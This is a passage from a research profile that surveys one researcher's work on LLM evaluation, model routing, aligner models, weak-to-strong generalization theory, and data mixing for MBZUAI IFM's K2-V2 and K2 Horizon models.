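Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates each. Averaged over all subjects, the wording mattered little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was typically around ten points. Wording mattered more when an LLM judged other models' answers. With 100 versions of the judge's instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of cases.

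LLM judges also differ systematically from human ones. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed that every answer has an underlying human preference score, and used measurable features to model how an LLM judge departs from it. For example, if a judge overrated long answers, they could include length as a feature and correct for it. In tests with six LLM judges and two benchmarks, the corrected ratings agreed better with human ones. The paper lists Yurochkin's affiliation as MBZUAI, where he had moved from IBM.

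A related problem is to predict the score of a model that nobody has trained yet. Scaling laws do this from a model's size and the amount of its training text, but families of models differ in how much they gain from the same resources. Fitting a separate law to each family requires several models from it. In *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), the prediction goes through a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. For a model of size $s$ in family $i$, trained on $t$ tokens, skill $k$ is

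$$\theta_{ik}=a_{ik}+b_k\log s+c_k\log t+d_k\log s\,\log t .$$

Only the starting level $a_{ik}$ is specific to a model family, and one small model is enough to estimate it. The other coefficients are the same for every family. If growing from 7 to 70 billion parameters raises reasoning by 1.2 units in one family, Sloth predicts the same gain in any other family trained on the same amount of text. In tests on 12 benchmarks, Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a comparable law based directly on size and training text. Its main risk is that a family whose training methods change as its models grow may not follow the shared coefficients.

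### Choosing a model for each question

Benchmark results can also guide routing, or choosing which LLM should answer a given query or task. Yurochkin came to routing through his work on model fusion. In *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise*, he, Hongyi Wang, Maia Polo, Sun and others had combined the outputs of several models, which requires running more than one model on each query. A router predicts the best model in advance, so only that model has to run.

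Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, built such a router from existing test results. For each question in a new task, it predicts whether each LLM will answer correctly from that LLM's results on the five most similar benchmark questions. It gives these predictions less weight the further the new task is from the benchmarks, and chooses the model that is best on average unless another is likely to do better. They tested it on 29 HELM datasets, treating each in turn as the new task, with 18 open models to choose from. The router's choices had an average accuracy of 69.4%, against 68.8% for always using Llama-2-70B, the best single model, and 77.3% for a perfect router. The chosen models averaged 50 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The router was limited by its predictions for unfamiliar questions, which were right only 59%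 of the time. With between 2 and 40 labelled examples from the new task, it matched Llama-2-70B using only models of at most 13 billion parameters.

That router did not account for price. *CARROT* (Somerstep, Polo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does, and Yurochkin and the University of Waterloo's Subha Maity led the work. For every query, CARROT predicts each model's error and cost, then chooses the model with the lowest weighted sum of the two. It has to predict cost because longer answers cost more and an answer's length is unknown in advance.

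Suppose model A has a predicted error of 0.10 and a cost of 1, and model B has a predicted error of 0.15 and a cost of 0.2. The router sends the query to the model with the lower weighted score. With 90% of the weight on error and the rest on cost, A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.155, so the router chooses B. With 99% on error, A scores 0.109 and B scores 0.151, so it chooses A. A user can change the weights without retraining the router.

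Somerstep and colleagues trained CARROT on the answers of 13 models to about 45,000 prompts. CARROT matched or exceeded the performance of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, at 30% of the cost on each of the main benchmarks they reported. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, no method can learn the best routing at a faster rate as the training data grow.

### Alignment as a separate step

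Alignment means making a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values. Developers usually align a model by training it further, but they must repeat this for every new model, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving the LLM unchanged and having a second, smaller model rewrite its answers. Lilian Ngweta, the first author, was at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

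In their argument, an answer consists of content and style. Learning the content takes a large model, because it includes everything the model knows. The aligner receives the content and only has to learn how to change the style, which should be much easier.

They trained aligners for three aims: ethical, factual and helpful answers. For training data, the open LLM Falcon-40B was given a few written principles and five worked examples, and it produced over 100,000 sets of a question, a poor answer and an improved one for each aim. They used the same data to train three "inspectors", small classifiers that score an answer from 0 to 1. An aligner rewrites an answer only if the matching inspector scores it below 0.5, and the inspectors score the answer again after each rewrite.

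GPT-4 then compared the rewritten answers with those of other systems. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred an unaligned Llama 2 model's answers after aligners based on Microsoft's small Phi-2 model had rewritten them. Jiaming Ji and colleagues trained the rival aligner on data curated by humans and GPT-4.

| Compared with | Synthetic questions | BeaverTails safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, unaligned | 84.0% | 81.1% |
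| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Llama-2-13B with the rival aligner | 64.4% | 35.4% |
| Llama-2-70B, unaligned | 82.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama-2-70B with the rival aligner | 64.6% | 39.1% |

The aligners beat the chat models, which Meta had aligned with large amounts of human feedback. The aligners also beat the rival on questions generated by the same process as their training data, but lost clearly to it on BeaverTails, an independent test set that is a better guide to how they would do on unfamiliar questions. The BeaverTails figures cover only the four of its 14 categories of harm that matched the aligners' aims, and no humans judged the answers.

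The factual aligner was the weakest of the three. Used alone, the Phi-2 version won only about half of its comparisons with the Llama 2 chat models. This fits the argument about style, since correcting a false statement requires knowledge a small model may not have. Ngweta and colleagues suggested this task may need more powerful aligners.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People cannot reliably correct work they don't fully understand, so human feedback will be harder to rely on if AI systems come to surpass the people who supervise them. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem by training a strong model on the answers of a weak one, which stands in for the human. Weak-to-strong generalization is the hope that the strong model will surpass its weak teacher.

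Yurochkin worked on the theory of weak-to-strong generalization with Seamus Somerstep, Maia Polo, Sun, Moulinath Banerjee and Ya'acov Ritov, all of Michigan. Two US government agencies and a gift from OpenAI supported the research. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Polo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a weak model that teaches a strong one to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon-7B, answered in good pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should learn the style without the mistake.

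Plain fine-tuning, which trains the student directly on the teacher's answers, passes on both. GPT-3.5 could easily list words that rhyme with "instruct" before such training, but afterward it produced an offer to be "instructin'" the user instead.

The theory describes the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, one of which is the target. The teacher uses a distorted version of the target concept. Let $\epsilon_w^2$ be the teacher's squared error, $\epsilon_s^2$ the untrained student's, and η the strength with which training holds the student near its starting point. If the teacher's mistakes are systematic, the expected error after fine-tuning is at least

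$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_w^2+\left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_s^2 .$$

With η = 0, the student inherits all of the teacher's error. With a very large η, the student learns nothing from the teacher. With η = 1, at least a quarter of each squared error remains, no matter how many answers the teacher supplies. Random mistakes do less harm because they average out with enough data.

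The proposed remedy, refinement, has the strong model rewrite the lessons before it learns from them:

1. Set aside some of the teacher's questions and answers as examples.
2. Put these examples in the strong model's prompt, followed by another of the training questions. The model picks up the style from the examples but answers from its own knowledge.
3. Repeat this for the remaining training questions.
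4. Fine-tune the strong model on its new answers.

For the film question, GPT-3.5 now named Paul Newman, still in pirate style. In the theory, the error after refinement is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}e^{-m\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of rewritten answers, $m$ the number of examples in the prompt, $d$ the number of values that describe a question, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the answers. $\alpha_k$ is the strong model's initial weight on concept $k$, and $k^*$ is the target. The first term shrinks with more rewritten answers and the second with more examples. A worse teacher makes ρ smaller, so the student needs more examples to identify the target.

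The proof depends on strong assumptions. The student must already have the target concept among those it mixes, answers must be a linear function of the question, and the student must treat the examples as independent of each other. The teacher's distorted answers must also have nothing in common with any concept except the target. This last assumption matters most for supervision by humans. A capable model might have "imitate this teacher" among its concepts and learn from flawed examples to repeat the teacher's mistakes, but the assumption excludes that possibility.

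In the pirate experiment, the teachers were four small open models and the students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. To limit the cost, the researchers tested the students on tinyBenchmarks' 100-question versions of two benchmarks. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 for content and for style. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on one of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, and compares refinement with two methods adapted from Burns and colleagues. The first, bootstrapping, trains a mid-sized model and then uses it to teach the strong one. The second is meant to reduce the teacher's influence when it is unsure. This method needs access to the student's weights, which OpenAI does not release, so the researchers approximated it by training the student on its own answers together with the teacher's. Each cell gives the content score, then the style score.

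| Teacher | Refinement | Bootstrapping | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

Refinement was the only method that kept the content good while also transferring most of the style, which it did with three of the four teachers. But a model like GPT-4o-mini can already talk like a pirate when asked, so the experiment tests whether weak examples can bring out an existing ability.

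The mathematics experiments are closer to the real problem because they aim to make the student more capable. The teachers had first trained on correct solutions. Plain fine-tuning on their answers often made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse than it was before, while refinement improved it. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger student, did better with refinement than with plain fine-tuning, but improved little over its original performance.

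Other theoretical papers from the same period reached more hopeful conclusions about plain fine-tuning. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success. In those papers, as in the work of Burns and colleagues, the student succeeds if it surpasses its teacher. Somerstep and colleagues argued that it must also surpass its own performance before fine-tuning, since otherwise the developer would have done better to leave it alone. This test is more useful when the aim is to add ability, as in mathematics. When the aim is to change behaviour, some loss of ability may be acceptable, and the student's original score is then more a baseline for measuring that loss than a minimum it has to reach.

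## Data mixing at MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, from 2025

Yurochkin left IBM in 2025. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's newsletter still listed him at IBM in March. By 20 November, according to his homepage, he was leading data mixing for pre-training at the Silicon Valley lab of the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a language model, and uses trillions of tokens of text. Middle East AI News reported that MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, launched the institute in May 2025 with a new Silicon Valley facility, so he probably joined between May and November.

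IFM develops large language models and, according to MBZUAI (2026), has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its founder is Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, who co-wrote *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise* with Yurochkin during Yurochkin's time at IBM. Unlike many developers, IFM publishes its models' training text as well as their weights, so outsiders can see what went into its data mixtures. It also publishes the code, the logs and copies of the model saved during training, and calls this policy "360-open".

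### Choosing the proportions

A model's training text comes from several sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. Data mixing sets each source's share of that text. The shares are nonnegative and sum to one. For a fixed number of training tokens, using more of one source means using less of the others. With three sources, the possible mixtures fill a triangle, as topic shares did in Yurochkin's dissertation.

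Nobody can afford to train a large model on every candidate mixture, so developers usually experiment on small ones:

1. Train many small models, each on a different mixture.
2. Test them, and fit a function that predicts a model's performance from the weights.
3. Find the weights with the best predicted performance, and train the large model on that mixture.

RegMix, which Qian Liu and colleagues published in 2025, treats the second step as a regression problem. *RegMix-D* (2026) extends the approach to mixtures that change during training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing methods by performance and cost.

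Suppose the small models' benchmark scores fit the function

$$S = 20\sqrt{w_{\text{web}}}+10\sqrt{w_{\text{code}}}+20\sqrt{w_{\text{maths}}}.$$

The square roots represent diminishing returns. Raising a source's share from zero to 25% helps as much as raising it from 25% to 100%. For a function of this form, the best weights are proportional to the squares of the coefficients, here 400, 100 and 400. That gives 44% web text, 11% code and 44% mathematics, which scores 30, compared with 28.9 for an equal split.

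This mixture may be wrong for a large model, which can learn more of the varied facts in web text. If the coefficients for the large model are 40, 20 and 20, its best mixture is 67% web text and 17% each of code and mathematics, for a score of 49.0. The mixture chosen on the small models would score 46.7.

Small trial runs can also mislead because they use too little data to need repetition, while the final run may need it. A trial run of 10 billion tokens with 44% mathematics needs 4.4 billion tokens of mathematics. A final run of 10 trillion tokens with the same mix needs 4.4 trillion, so if the developer has only one trillion, the model must train on that data more than four times.

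### K2-V2 and deliberate repetition

MBZUAI announced IFM's K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 5 December 2025 (*K2*, 2025). The model's technical report, *K2-V2* (2025), lists Yurochkin as a core contributor, along with Yuekai Sun and Hongyi Wang, his co-authors since the work on model fusion.

The team pre-trained K2-V2 on about 12 trillion tokens, most of them from text written by people. Web archives capture the same page year after year, and sites copy from each other, so a raw collection repeats some documents thousands of times. The team first removed exact copies, which reduced the collection from 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion. It then compared compact fingerprints of the remaining documents to find near-copies, and kept one from each group.

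After that, the team deliberately put some repetition back. A page that survives on the web for years is more likely to be worth reading, so the team used the number of copies as a rough sign of quality. Web documents with two to five copies received a weight of 3, those with up to 100 a weight of 5, those with up to 1,000 a weight of 8, and those with more a weight of 10. The team chose these weights by judgment, guided by some small-scale experiments.

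The rule's obvious weakness is that it gave the highest weight to the largest groups of near-copies, even though the team's own analysis found that groups of 1,000 or more usually consist of disclaimers, terms and conditions, and similar boilerplate. This probably did little harm, since such documents made up only about 0.01% of the mixture. A separate quality filter had a much larger effect. It selected about a fifth of the web text, and that fifth made up 42% of the web text in the mixture.

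English web pages made up 52% of the mixture, web pages with computer-generated questions and answers 16%, code 8% and mathematics 3%. The published shares total only about 88%, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

The contributor list names Yurochkin under mid-training data, supervised fine-tuning and evaluation, but not among the twelve people credited with the pre-training data. The role on his homepage, which dates from two weeks before K2-V2's release, therefore probably refers to the models that came next.

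### Reasoning in the middle of training

Mid-training comes between pre-training and the final tuning of a model's behaviour. K2-V2's mid-training used another 2.7 trillion tokens in four stages, and the team again had to choose a data mixture. They wanted to extend the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and to teach it to reason step by step, without the model losing what it had already learned.

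Text that shows reasoning in full is scarce, so the team generated its own. The team collected 250 million mathematics problems and had two open models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write solutions that showed their reasoning. For subjects without checkable answers, it combined real users' questions with more than 100 templates for different ways of thinking. In one template, illustrated with a question about how to have an epic water fight, the model gives a quick intuitive answer, then a careful analysis, and then reconciles the two.

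The table shows percentage scores on five of the benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. In Countdown, the model has to make a target number from a set of given numbers, and in HellaSwag it has to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Benchmark | Before mid-training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
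| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 46.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.3 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 43.9 | 55.1 |
| Countdown | 1.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 75.6 |
| MMLU | 74.3 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |

Reasoning improved greatly, while MMLU and HellaSwag scores hardly changed. AIME scores fell in the last stage, when the mixture shifted to code and books because very long reasoning texts are hard to obtain. Some scores jumped at the start of a stage and then stayed flat, which the team interpreted as a change in how the model answered rather than new knowledge.

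Memorisation of the questions probably does not explain the AIME result. When given the earlier sentences of a 2025 question, K2-V2 reproduced the next one exactly 14% of the time, and most of these matches were the formulaic closing sentence. Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, did so 23% of the time but scored only 1.7% on the test. The comparison is weak evidence about which model had better pre-training, however, because Qwen2.5-72B had no comparable reasoning data in its mid-training, as far as the IFM team knew.

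The team also found that K2-V2 solved over 80% of AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts. This measure may indicate how much a model can still gain from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. To support this idea, the team cited *Limitations of RL*, a project that Yurochkin and four others had published in April 2025.

### K2 Horizon and the larger model's mixture

IFM launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), lists Yurochkin as a workstream lead for both pre-training and mid-training data, and also under post-training data. It is the first of the two reports to credit him with work on pre-training data.

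For K2 Horizon, the team used predicted benchmark scores to choose the data mixture, instead of setting the weights by hand as in K2-V2. It trained small models on candidate mixtures, fitted scaling laws to the results, and used those laws to predict each mixture's scores at the size of the final models. Yurochkin had worked on a similar forecasting problem at IBM in the Sloth paper.

Of three candidate mixtures, the one that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to score worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and worked examples of instructions helped small models quickly, but their benefit levelled off, while web text became more valuable as the models grew. Based on this forecast, the team instead chose a mixture with a large share of web text.

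At 32 billion parameters, the predicted gap between the best and worst candidates was about two points on the benchmark average. A modest forecasting error could change the order of mixtures that close together. IFM trained its 32-billion-parameter model only on the chosen mixture, so the predicted order cannot be checked against finished models of that size. The result is still a good reason to distrust a ranking from a single small model size.

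The team concluded that tuning the proportions mattered less than finding new and varied text. Four of the six models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic, whereas K2-V2's training data had been mostly natural. Synthetic text also eases the shortage of specialised sources. K2-V2's collection of mathematical text contained about 344 billion tokens. For K2 Horizon, the team turned the same 250 million problems into more than three trillion tokens of solutions, study guides and dialogues.

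A language model that writes millions of exercises tends to write the same few over and over. To prevent this in programming, the team built each request from randomly chosen parts:

1. Pick one of 1,304 algorithms or data structures as the subject.
2. Add a snippet of real code as inspiration for the setting and style.
3. Choose the difficulty, the field of application, how precisely to state the task, and other features. These settings alone have about 50 million combinations.
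4. Have GPT-OSS-120B write the task, then have it write a solution with its reasoning.

The subjects and settings together allow 66 billion different requests, and the team generated 259 million tasks. Even tasks on the same subject shared only about 1% of their five-token sequences on average. But 73% of the tasks ended by wishing the reader good luck, and the team deleted the phrase.

The team did not check most of the synthetic answers. It ran none of the generated code and did not compare the mathematical solutions with known results. It argued that a model learns from every token in a document by predicting it from the text before it. A solution that ends in a wrong answer may still contain thousands of valid steps, and discarding it would lose those steps and make the collection less varied. The team removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as unfinished solutions and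 endless loops.

This works best if the mistakes are scattered. If GPT-OSS-120B repeats the same error across thousands of solutions, the error is systematic, like those of the weak teachers in Yurochkin's earlier research, and more solutions from the same model would only reinforce it. The team used a second model for part of the mathematics, which offers some protection as long as the two models make different mistakes.

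Reading the data also showed that most of the mathematics problems with the longest solutions asked whether a large number is prime or what its prime factors are. The team had expected the problems with the longest solutions to be the hardest. Such questions were only 4% of the collection but accounted for 59% of the Qwen3 solutions that exceeded the length limit and 70% of those from GPT-OSS-120B. More than 80% of all the problems came from automatic templates, and the team saw much room to improve them.

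In a comparison with four other open-weight models of the time, K2 Horizon's largest model came first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step computer tasks, but did worse on expert-level science. These scores reflect the architecture and later training as well as the data, so they do not measure the quality of the data mixture alone.
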